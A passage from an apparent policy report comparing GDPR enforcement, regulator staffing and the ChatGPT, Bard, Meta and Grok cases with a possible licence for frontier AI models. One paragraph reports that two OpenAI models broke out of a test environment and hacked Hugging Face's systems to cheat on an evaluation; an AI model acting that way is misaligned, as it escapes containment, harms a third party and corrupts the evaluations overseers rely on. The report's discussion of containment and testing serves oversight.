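0.5 × 0.8 × €400 million = €160 million

Ten years' delay then reduces its value today:

€160 million ÷ 1.08¹⁰ ≈ €74 million

If the company expects to gain more than €74 million, measured in today's money, the fine alone will not deter it. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

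| Change | Expected penalty in today's money |
|---|---|
| None | €74 million |
| The company pays after three years | €127 million |
| Discovery and a fine are certain | €148 million |
| The fine is twice as large | €148 million |
| The company values early money at 25 per cent a year | €17 million |
| The authority cannot collect | €0 |

Cutting seven years from the process raises the established company's expected penalty by about 70 per cent, less than the 100 per cent from doubling either the fine or the chance of discovery. A young company competing for customers may care far more about the next two years than about a fine in ten, which is why the figure in the fifth row is so low. The calculation also leaves out the people whose data the company misuses, for whom ending an unlawful practice seven years sooner could matter much more than a larger fine.

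The GDPR allows larger fines. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the location fine amounts to roughly half a day's sales. The maximum fine, 4 per cent of that revenue, would have been about $14 billion.

For an ordinary company, the expected fine is tiny. Excluding the three largest fines, authorities imposed about €156 million in 2025, or about €18 for each of the 8.8 million companies that the European Commission assumed in its 2012 cost estimates. A company that breaks the law faces a higher expected fine than one that obeys it, but the difference would have to be very large to justify an impact assessment, which the Commission expected to cost at least €14,000 in its examples. Companies that carry out such assessments carefully must have other reasons, such as customers who ask for them, fear of bad publicity, or a wish to obey the law. The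 calculation leaves out orders to stop processing, which may worry some companies more than a fine.

### Why before-and-after comparisons cannot settle the question

Penalties were much smaller before 2018. In 2013, Hamburg's data protection authority fined Google €145,000 for the wireless data its Street View cars had collected, close to the German maximum of €150,000 for a negligent breach. Britain fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018 for its part in the Cambridge Analytica affair. That was the maximum under the old law, which applied because the breach predated the GDPR. Authorities in several countries could not impose fines at all. Even a certain and immediate fine of €145,000 would be about one five-hundredth of the €74 million in the example.

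If large companies became more careful after May 2018, the obvious explanation is that carelessness had become far more expensive. On the day general notification ended, the GDPR also covered more companies outside Europe, strengthened people's rights over their data, introduced a general duty to report data breaches, and changed which authority handled cross-border cases.

The available measures of harm changed too. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 6,521 breach notifications in 2025, half of them about letters or e-mails sent to the wrong person. Comparing that number with one from a year when most organisations had no duty to report breaches would mainly show the effect of the new duty. The number of complaints is hardly a better measure, since people complain more when they know their rights and when complaining is easy. In 2025 the Data Protection Commission noticed many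 complaints written with the help of AI.

Comparing countries would be a more promising method. If notification and prior checking had protected people, ending them should have made more difference in France, where many projects had needed the CNIL's approval, than in Sweden, which had exempted as much as it thought the directive allowed. The new fines arrived in both countries at once, so their effects would partly cancel out. But the comparison would need a measure of harm that both countries recorded in the same way before and after 2018, and no such series seems to exist. It would also have to account for Sweden gaining the power to fine only with the reform, whereas France already had it.

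The enforcement figures measure how the current system performs, including how long its largest cases take and how little of the money from fines it has collected. We can't tell from them whether ending notification made people more or less safe, because no change in outcomes after 2018 can be attributed to that decision alone.

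## Do the regulators have the staff?

How quickly an authority can enforce the law depends partly on how many people it can put on a case. Europe's data protection authorities employed 2,966 people in 2019, which the European Commission calculates was 42 per cent more than in 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR. Their combined budget rose by 49 per cent over the same period, to €249 million. The 2016 figures in the table were calculated from the Commission's growth rates, and the total includes Norway and Iceland.

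| Authority | Staff in 2016 | Staff in 2019 | Forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (18 authorities) | 584 | 888 | 1,002 |
| France | 197 | 215 | 225 |
| Spain | 150 | 170 | 220 |
| Netherlands | 73 | 179 | 188 |
| Ireland | 52 | 140 | 176 |
| Greece | 39 | 33 | 46 |
| All countries | about 2,090 | 2,966 | 3,372 |

Ireland's data protection authority nearly tripled its staff in three years, while Greece's shrank. Germany's authorities have a large combined staff but average only about 49 people each.

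In 2019 the authorities had about €84,000 per employee to cover offices, equipment and travel as well as pay, which is not much for a regulator that wants to hire experienced software engineers.

### What the authorities' staff said

In 2014, before the GDPR, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reported that most authorities could not afford high-quality specialists or new technology for collecting and analysing evidence. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) found that these gaps remained, although the authorities had more money and staff.

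For the newer study, FRA held 70 interviews with the authorities of all 27 EU countries between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, it spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and an official responsible for complaints, investigations or penalties.

An overwhelming majority of interviewees said their authorities lacked the resources to do everything the GDPR requires. Interviewees in only six countries thought their authority had enough staff. In almost ten countries, they said their authority had too few information technology experts, and one authority had just two. Interviewees from at least eight authorities said they had trained such specialists and then lost them to private companies that paid more.

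FRA did not check these statements, and officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to call themselves overworked. But there is some support from justice ministries, which have little reason to exaggerate a shortage that their own governments would have to fund. Lithuania's Ministry of Justice audited the country's authority in 2021 and concluded that it would need twice as many people to do its job. Studies for the Dutch justice ministry also confirmed that the authority there was short of money.

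The EDPB also reported that staff and budgets had continued to grow at almost all authorities by the end of 2023. Yet 23 authorities described themselves as understaffed that year, only one fewer than in 2022, and 20 considered their funding insufficient. Authorities had acquired new duties, such as supervising the EU's border databases, so a larger staff did not necessarily mean more time for each task.

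Interviewees told FRA that their authorities had coped by cutting back on public information, advice to companies and lawmakers, and cooperation with other countries. Some could not investigate potentially risky processing on their own initiative. In two countries, the authority could investigate only in the capital because travel cost too much.

### Why complaints come before inspections

This choice of what to drop follows from the law. Article 57 of the GDPR requires an authority to handle every complaint and investigate it to an appropriate extent. It also requires the authority to monitor and enforce the regulation, but sets no minimum number of inspections. A person whose complaint goes unanswered can take the authority to court, but nobody sues an authority for failing to inspect an organisation that no one has complained about. FRA's interviewees said that cases over unanswered complaints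 were becoming more common and were expensive to defend.

Suppose an authority has 20 investigators, each able to handle 100 complaints a year. If it receives 1,600 complaints, 16 investigators deal with them and four are free for inspections. If complaints then rise by a quarter, to 2,000, handling them takes all 20 investigators and inspections stop. A rise of that size is realistic, since a member of staff at one authority told FRA that complaints there had gone up by 80 per cent in two years.

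The EU institutions' regulator, the EDPS, has had a similar surge in complaints. Its *2025 Annual Activity Report* records 2,725 complaints about matters outside its powers, up from 555 in 2024. The EDPS thinks this is partly because AI tools send people to the wrong regulator. Its staff still had to read and answer each complaint. It also received 133 complaints within its powers, concluded 79, and ended the year with 180 open.

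However, a large number of complaints does not always stop inspections. The EDPS carried out six audits or visits in 2025, one more than its target, and most of the 2,725 complaints probably needed only a short reply. Better organisation can also help. The Danish authority cut its processing times from between two and four years in 2015 to less than a year in 2022, and used some of the time it saved for advice and other preventive work.

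Licence applications would probably compete with inspections for staff in the same way, because a company that cannot start without an answer will press hard for one. The authorities seem to have foreseen this in 2011, when they asked to be allowed to leave filings unexamined. A licensing body would therefore need some inspectors who keep inspecting even when applications pile up, so that someone is looking for what applicants leave out.

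### Who examines frontier models now?

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test frontier models, but they depend on agreements with the developers.

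| Body | Total staff | Technical evaluators | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | more than 140 | most of the roughly 40 people in its AI safety unit | €46.5 million at the start |
| UK AI Security Institute | more than its technical staff | more than 100 technical staff, including researchers | £66 million a year |
| US CAISI | not given | not given | $10 million in fiscal 2026 |

The AI Office's safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower number in July 2026.

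Three days after Stan's article, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the safety unit as extra staff, it would have had more than 70 people by the autumn. But a New York Times investigation in late September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), still put the unit at about 40. The 38 may work elsewhere in the office, may not have started yet, or may be largely the existing team under a new description.

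The office has had trouble hiring before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had recruited 27 technology specialists but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. That November the office planned to hire 53 more people, though partly for other duties under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the present unit's staff.

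The British institute, AISI, is the best equipped of the three. It lists 100 or more technical staff, separate from its policy, operations and strategy teams, and has priority access to computing power. Its budget is up to £660,000 per technical employee, although that money also pays for the other teams.

In the United States, CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to the news site FedScoop. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which may include money from other sources. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. If an experienced engineer costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 engineers and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's official web page now calls it NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation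 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and describes the agreements with developers as voluntary.

### How many cases would each reviewer have?

The number of approval requests per available examiner is a rough test of the fear that these requests would overwhelm regulators.

For data protection, the Commission estimated that there were 650,000 notifications and 16,000 prior checks in 2009. Dividing these by the authorities' 2016 staff of about 2,090 gives roughly 310 notifications and eight prior checks per employee. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the authorities probably had fewer staff in 2009, in which case the load per employee was heavier.

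Under Sweden's old licensing system, the Data Inspection Board had handled 18,000 applications by the spring of 1979, or about 3,000 a year. If it had had its 2016 staff of about 48, each person would have had more than 60 applications a year, though the simplified procedure would have left only about 22 for full examination. The board probably had fewer staff in the 1970s.

There are far fewer frontier models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, or about 47 a year. The current rate must be higher, because the companies released few models in the early years.

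The total depends heavily on which releases are counted. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, has a wider list of 338 releases from many developers between January 2025 and October 2026, or about 184 a year. The list includes major models that anyone can download, but leaves out image, video and speech models. It also counts closely related models separately, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in the same month and which a regulator could presumably examine together.

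Licensing only major models would mean fewer cases. The same list shows five new versions of Anthropic's large Opus model from February to September 2026. If all four companies released major models at that pace, there would be about 30 a year. Counting by computing power gives a similar number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a source that records six new models in two months, each trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, which would be 36 a year.

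Internal models could increase the number again. Developers test many versions that they never release, and use some of them in their own work. No public count exists, so the table's figure of three internal versions worth examining for every release by the four companies is an assumption. The staff figure in the frontier model rows is the 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

| Cases | Cases a year | Staff | Cases per person |
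|---|---|---|---|
| EU notifications, 2009 | 650,000 | 2,090 | 311 |
| Swedish licences, 1973–79 | 3,000 | 48 (assumed) | 63 |
| EU prior checks, 2009 | 16,000 | 2,090 | 8 |
| Four AI companies' releases, plus internal versions | 188 | 40 | 4.7 |
| Releases by many AI developers | 184 | 40 | 4.6 |
| Four AI companies' releases | 47 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Their major models only | 30 | 40 | 0.8 |

The data protection rows count all of the authorities' staff, including press officers and complaint handlers, so the people who examined prior checks must have had many more than eight each. The AI Office's safety unit also has work besides applications, but even if only half of the unit were available for them, each person would have between two and three releases a year from the four companies.

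Experience with notification is therefore a poor reason to expect that licence applications for frontier models would overwhelm a regulator with paperwork. A legislature could still create that problem by requiring a licence for every small update, or for every business that builds a product on someone else's model.

### What a single review takes

A low caseload does not guarantee quick decisions, though. By the end of 2019, Ireland's regulator had been the lead authority in 127 cross-border cases, by the European Commission's count, and it had 140 employees. That is fewer than one case per employee, yet its large inquiries into technology companies have typically taken about three years.

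Reviewing a frontier model may take much more work than reviewing a notification form. Suppose a proper review takes ten specialists six weeks, or 60 person-weeks, and each specialist works 44 weeks a year. A unit of 40 people doing nothing else could complete 29 reviews a year. That is almost enough for the 30 major models, but reviewing all 47 releases by the four companies would take 64 people, and reviewing the wider list would take about 250.

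Sixty person-weeks may be too optimistic. DSIT, the British ministry responsible for the AI Security Institute, says in its annual report for 2025–26 that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute dates from late 2023, so that is about a dozen a year. Its staff also do research, and there were fewer of them at first, so a body that concentrated on licensing could probably work faster. But the British figure comes from actual testing, and it is well below 47.

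Model releases also cluster. In February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. With ten specialists on each, those three reviews would occupy 30 of the unit's 40 people, and a fifth application that month would have to wait. If the regulator hired only enough staff for an average month, some companies would wait in busy ones. Hiring enough for the busiest month would leave some experts idle for part of the year, though they could spend that time on research or inspections.

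The cost of computing power is another constraint. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable of cyberattacks than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If each review used $500,000 of computing, 47 reviews would cost $23.5 million, more than twice CAISI's appropriation. A regulator that ran smaller tests to save money could meet its deadlines and still approve a dangerous model.

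Regulators also need a secure place to run the tests. Stan reports that, that same month, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. A regulator that tests such models on its own computers has to contain them at least as well as the developer can. If it uses the developer's computers instead, it avoids the expense of containing the models but relies on the company applying for the license to set up the test properly.

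Licence fees could pay for much of this. A €2 million fee for each of the 47 releases would raise €94 million a year, about a third of what Europe's data protection authorities together expected to spend in 2020. The companies could easily afford it, though a start-up might not.

Finding the people would be harder. Frontier companies compete for the same specialists, and several of those now in government came from these companies. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the AI Office recruited one of its safety staff from Google. Such people know how the companies work, which is useful in an examiner, but they may also have friends there, own shares or want to work there in future. A member of staff at one data protection authority told FRA how hard it was to find a specialist without such links, even in a field with many thousands of employers. If a frontier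 regulator refused to hire anyone who had recently worked for a company applying for a licence, it would reduce conflicts of interest but exclude many of the people best able to test the models.

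## Did after-the-fact enforcement hold back AI products?

Europe's data protection authorities are short of engineers and have no general power to license AI products, but they have delayed or interrupted several well-known ones. The best-documented cases concern ChatGPT in Italy, Google's chatbot Bard, Meta's plan to train its models on Europeans' posts, and the training of the chatbot Grok on posts from X.

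### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had no office in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so the Italian authority, known as the Garante, could act alone. The Garante seems to have had no advance notice. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its inquiry began with press reports that a software bug on 20 March 2023 had shown users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed names, e-mail addresses and the last four digits of payment cards, for up to 440 people in Italy.

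Self-assessment had not worked as the GDPR intended either. OpenAI later gave the Garante an impact assessment, but its first draft was dated 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT launched. By March, ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy.

On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated, using its power under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR to limit or ban processing. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check that users were at least 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked access from Italy.

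Less than two weeks later, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. The company had until 30 April to explain its training, ask users their age, and let users and non-users object to the use of their data. It also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training and instead use either consent or "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if the controller's reasons outweigh the effect on people. The service returned on 28 April, as Fortune (2023) reported, 29 days after the order.

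The Garante clearly caused some of the changes. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to object to training until the Garante intervened. The company offered its new objection form to users across Europe, so Europeans outside Italy also benefited without having their service interrupted.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the European investigations with more than this, arguing that OpenAI would not have established a European presence or published a European privacy policy voluntarily. The dates cast some doubt on this claim. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and said it had already improved its privacy notice that month.

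### How the Italian fine fell

The penalty took much longer than the order. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided in November to fine OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58 per cent of its 2023 turnover. It announced the decision on 20 December, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first on generative AI under the GDPR.

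More than a third of the fine, €5.68 million, was for failing to run a publicity campaign as ordered. The Garante had told OpenAI to inform Italians about the training through radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview and some advertisements without that agreement. Another €320,000 was for failing to report the bug to the Garante, and the other €9 million was for violations concerning the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks.

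By then, the company had a lead authority, because Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland at that point, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

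The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before February 2024. It had sent Ireland only the breaches it considered ongoing, apparently the complaint about inaccurate information. The court replied that an authority's competence cannot depend on whether a breach is over, because a judge would then have to examine the breach before knowing who was entitled to investigate it. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made its final decision.

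Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority can take up the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) presumes that it will deal with the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis by legal scholars, doubts that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If they are right, nobody can now punish OpenAI for what it did around the launch. The EDPB's opinion gives some support to the first view, since the board expects a transferred case to continue before the new authority. The scholars think the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

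The ruling also gives a company under investigation in several countries a reason to open an office in the one whose regulator it prefers, before any authority reaches a decision. PPC Land notes that OpenAI incorporated its Irish company four days after the bug, though the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

### Google's Bard

Google opened Bard, which it later renamed Gemini, to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. In May it extended the service to about 180 countries, none of them in the EU. It then told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead authority, that it intended to launch in the EU in mid-June.

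The Irish authority's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, told Politico that the authority had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment. Google postponed the launch. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about a month after the planned date and 114 days after its American launch. Google had given users more information and more control over their data, and it agreed to send the authority a report on Bard after three months.

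The Irish authority used no formal power, and Google was not clearly required to show it the impact assessment unless that assessment had found a high residual risk. But Italy had just shown that an authority could take a chatbot offline within days, and a ban shortly after launch would have embarrassed Google more than a month's delay.

Because the authority had not ordered anything, Google had nothing to challenge in court, and it gained little legal certainty. In September 2024, fourteen months after Bard launched in Europe running on PaLM 2, the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop that model. The inquiry was not among the four large ones the authority concluded in 2025.

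### Meta's pause

Meta gave more notice. It says it had been telling European authorities since March 2024 that it wanted to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It began notifying users in May and planned to start training on 26 June. Earlier in June, the campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and asked the authorities to use their urgent powers.

On 14 June, Meta agreed to delay training without an order from the Irish authority. The authority said this followed "intensive engagement", while Meta said it was disappointed by the authority's request. The authority then asked the EDPB for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models and received it in December. Meta started training on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned.

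Cross-Border Data Forum says that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. It lists clearer notices, an easier way to object, removal of identifying details from the data, and filters on the models' output. These changes are useful, but Meta kept the core of its plan. It still used adults' public posts on the basis of legitimate interest, and anyone who disliked this still had to object. Noyb had wanted Meta to ask for consent first.

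Opponents then went to court in Germany. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's urgent request to stop the training. In its preliminary view, Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The court noted that this matched the position of the Irish authority, which had not taken action against Meta and intended to monitor the training. In August a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because the case was not urgent enough. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the training was lawful.

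Meta also paused in Britain in June 2024 at the regulator's request, but announced in September that it would go ahead. The regulator said that it had not approved the processing and that Meta remained responsible for complying with the law. British and EU data protection law were still very similar, so the delay probably lasted three months in Britain and eleven in the EU mostly because the regulators handled the case differently.

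### X and Grok

On 7 May 2024, X began using the public posts of its European users to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Irish authority had been discussing the plan with X for months and said it was surprised that the training had begun. Most users could not have found out until late July, when people noticed a new setting that allowed X to use their posts by default.

In August the Irish authority asked the High Court for an urgent order under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets the court suspend or prohibit processing. On 8 August, about three months after the training began, X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. X made that commitment permanent in September, and the authority ended the case. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against an AI system before.

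The court never decided whether the training was lawful, because X gave its undertaking first. The Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025. In February 2026 it opened another, into the use of Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children. The 2024 undertaking would have been little help against that problem, since it dealt with training data rather than what users could make the model produce.

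### What happens to an unlawfully trained model?

Stopping the use of the posts did not remove what Grok had already learned from them. The opinion that the Irish authority had requested during Meta's pause, the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, addresses this problem. It does not make every unlawfully trained model unlawful to use. Much depends on whether personal data remain in the model and on who uses it:

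| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and its developer uses it | The authority must decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful |
| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company should check, in proportion to the risk, whether the developer trained it lawfully |
| The model is truly anonymous | The unlawful training does not in itself make later use unlawful |

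A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, whether by attacking the model or by asking it ordinary questions. The developer must provide evidence of this. Even if the model is anonymous, the authority can punish the developer for the original training, and the GDPR still applies to any new personal data that users enter.

The EDPB's list of possible remedies includes fines, temporary limits and the deletion of unlawfully processed data. If those are not enough, an authority may order the developer to delete the whole training dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. A developer that had to delete its model could lose an investment of hundreds of millions of euros because of data that made up a small part of the training material.

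The obvious alternative is to remove only the unlawful data, but this is hard because a model does not store its training examples in separate places. Training adjusts the model's numbers a little after each batch of examples, and every adjustment starts from where the last one ended. Suppose a model consists of one number, which begins at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it sees. The examples are 10, 20 and 40:

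0 → 5 → 12.5 → 26.25

Someone then asks the developer to remove the 20. The developer can't do this by subtracting the 7.5 that the example added, because the 20 also changed the starting point for the next step. Subtracting 7.5 from the final result gives 18.75, but a model trained without the 20 would have gone from 5 straight towards 40 and ended at 22.5. A large language model has billions of such numbers and is trained on trillions of words.

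The reliable solution is to retrain the model without the data. A developer that has saved earlier versions can restart from the last one saved before the data was used, but this avoids little retraining if the data came early. Other methods need less computation. They adjust the finished model until it no longer repeats the information, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone, and rewording a question or training the model further sometimes brings it back.

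OpenAI's account of its practice is consistent with this. It told the Garante that when someone asks it to erase information, it prevents ChatGPT from returning that information and excludes it from the training of future models. Neither step changes the current model. OpenAI also argued that the model is not a database and that personal data lose their identifiable form during training. In a later opinion, the EDPB did not accept this argument as a general rule and required evidence for each model.

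The problem shrinks over time if developers keep their promise, because they replace their models often and can leave the data out of the next one. For data protection, a few months with an output filter may be tolerable. But that would be a poor remedy if thousands of other people already had copies of the model on their computers, since the developer could neither filter nor replace those copies.

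### How many releases were late?

Four cases cannot show how common such delays are. GovAI, a British research organisation, therefore checked when 375 model releases from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the US, the EU and the UK. It found that 11 per cent reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for the UK.

These shares correspond to about 41 releases in the EU and 27 in the UK. The total of 68 matches the number of delays and non-releases for which GovAI looked for a cause, so a model that was late in both places seems to count twice. GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. Data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data, appeared to be the main regulatory barrier. Models that handle images, audio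 or live video faced more difficulty than text models.

Meta had the highest rates, with about 26 per cent of its releases affected in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. GovAI suggests that the overall rate was higher in the EU because authorities there enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Meta's longer pause in the EU fits this explanation.

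The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a capabilities index at the time. The EU waited once, in 2024, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but European software developers could build on the model from the first day.

In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. If they released 20 models in that time, which is about their average pace, and each had an 11 per cent chance of a delay in the EU, they would have had none about one time in ten:

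0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10

They probably released more than 20, so luck is a fairly unlikely explanation. GovAI suggests that the companies have become better at complying and the rules have become clearer. The main interruption in 2026 came from US export controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how Anthropic then suspended two models for all users in June.

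### Why did the companies wait?

GovAI inferred the causes of the delays from public sources and calls its attributions tentative. Such sources are typically company statements, regulators' announcements and news reports. A company that blames regulation may be telling the truth, but it may also be hiding an unfinished product or campaigning for a change in the law. The think tank CEPA reports that many European policymakers believe American companies have slowed their European launches to make a political point.

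Meta's AI assistant shows how hard it is to tell how much regulation delayed a product. When Meta paused its training plans in June 2024, it said it could not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being, because without local data Europeans would get a second-rate product. In March 2025 it launched the assistant there anyway, with a model it had not trained on EU users' posts, so the pause evidently did not make a launch impossible. Perhaps Meta's standards changed, or the assistant had improved for other reasons, or the original statement was partly a bargaining position. Someone who had only the 2024 statement would have blamed the regulator for the whole delay.

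"Regulation caused the delay" can also describe three different situations. The law may forbid what the company wants to do. It may be so unclear that the company's lawyers advise waiting. Or the company may have left its paperwork too late, as the Irish authority's comments on Bard suggest. A clearer law would help with the second problem, but the company could have avoided the third by writing its impact assessment earlier.

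The length of a delay shows little about whether it did any good. To weigh the benefit against the loss, one would have to know what the company changed while it waited, whether those changes protected anyone, and what people used in the meantime. Someone in Paris who could not use Claude 3 Opus on the web for 71 days could still use ChatGPT, so the loss was probably modest, but GovAI's figures do not measure it. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute quotes one of the researchers, John Lidiard, who asks policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, as long as they also consider what the delays achieved.

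The absence of delays in 2026 is ambiguous for a similar reason. GovAI compared European release dates with American ones, so it would find no delay if a company now finished its European paperwork before launching anywhere. The GDPR could still be affecting the product and perhaps the date of the American launch.

### An informal gate

None of these companies needed a licence, but Google and Meta both behaved for a while as if they did. They told the authority about their plans, waited when it was dissatisfied, and went ahead once it stopped objecting. In this sense the GDPR worked as an informal gate, supported by the authorities' power to ban the product later. The gate did not close in time in the other two cases:

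| Case | Days in use in the EU before the company stopped or the authority ordered it to | Days of delay or interruption |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 120 | 29 |
| Bard | 0 | about 30 |
| Meta's training | 0 | 335 |
| Grok's training | 93 | permanent for the posts concerned |

The difference was mostly in how the companies acted. Google and Meta had large European businesses and long experience with the Irish authority. OpenAI had neither when it launched ChatGPT, and said it had fewer than 400 employees at the beginning of 2023. X was already talking to the authority but started anyway. A licensing requirement would have made the duty to wait explicit for all four, although a company willing to ignore its regulator might have ignored that duty too.

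Informal review was sometimes faster than a formal procedure. Bard launched about a month later than planned, a shorter delay than the eight weeks an authority has for prior consultation. But a company could not know how long it would wait, because there was no deadline, no list of required documents and no definition of a complete application. Meta waited eleven months, partly because the Irish authority wanted an opinion from all its European colleagues. A legislature could have given a licensing body a fixed time to decide, though a body that lacked staff might then have refused applications or asked for more information to pause the deadline.

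As with formal consultation, a company that waits gets little protection in return. A regulator normally needs a reason to withdraw a licence, whereas Google waited, made changes, and still faced an inquiry into the model behind Bard. This benefits the public because the authority remains free to act if it learns something new.

Outsiders can see very little of the process. The public learned why Bard was late because an official answered a journalist's question. There was no published application, no decision with reasons, and no list of what Google had changed at the authority's request. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many other products authorities have delayed or altered in private conversations, or how many they looked at and wrongly let through.

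The lack of a formal decision also makes the outcome harder for opponents to challenge. In many systems, a person who objects to a licence can ask a court to review the regulator's reasons. The Irish authority did not approve Meta's training, so opponents had no approval to challenge. Yet the court in Cologne treated the authority's decision not to intervene as support for its own view that the training was probably lawful, and the authority never had to defend that decision there.

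Opinion 28/2024 made up for some of this. Like the French authority's general authorisation for whistleblowing hotlines, it turned questions from a particular case into public guidance that other companies could use. But it leaves many questions to be decided case by case, so a developer can read it and still not know whether its model is lawful.

The informal gate applies to few companies that do not approach the regulator themselves. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the violations included a late impact assessment, the same failing as OpenAI's three years earlier. The Garante has also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Italy, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it. Like Clearview AI, DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU,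 so regulators have less influence over it than over Google or Meta.

However, the GDPR covers far more products than a licence for frontier models would. It applies to any product that uses Europeans' personal data, whether a small chatbot for teenagers or the most capable model in the world. Researchers at GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release up to May 2026, but they cautioned that this could change once enforcement began in August (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

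The GDPR is narrower in the dangers it covers. The Garante could restrict ChatGPT because OpenAI had not explained how it used personal data. If a model had excellent privacy notices but could help someone attack a power grid, a data protection authority would have no obvious ground to restrict it. The GDPR may also apply too late. OpenAI told the Garante that it had trained GPT-3 in the United States before ChatGPT's launch, and that the GDPR did not apply at that time. A developer that trained a dangerous model abroad and used it only internally might never have to contact a European data protection authority.

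## What would a frontier model licence require, and what has been tried?

A licence could cover a dangerous model that its developer never releases, which the GDPR might not, but only if the law required approval early enough. A developer trains a frontier model for several months in a building full of chips, tests it and uses it internally, and then usually releases it. A legislature can require a licence for the building, for any of these steps, or for the company itself, and the applicant would have to prove something different in each case.

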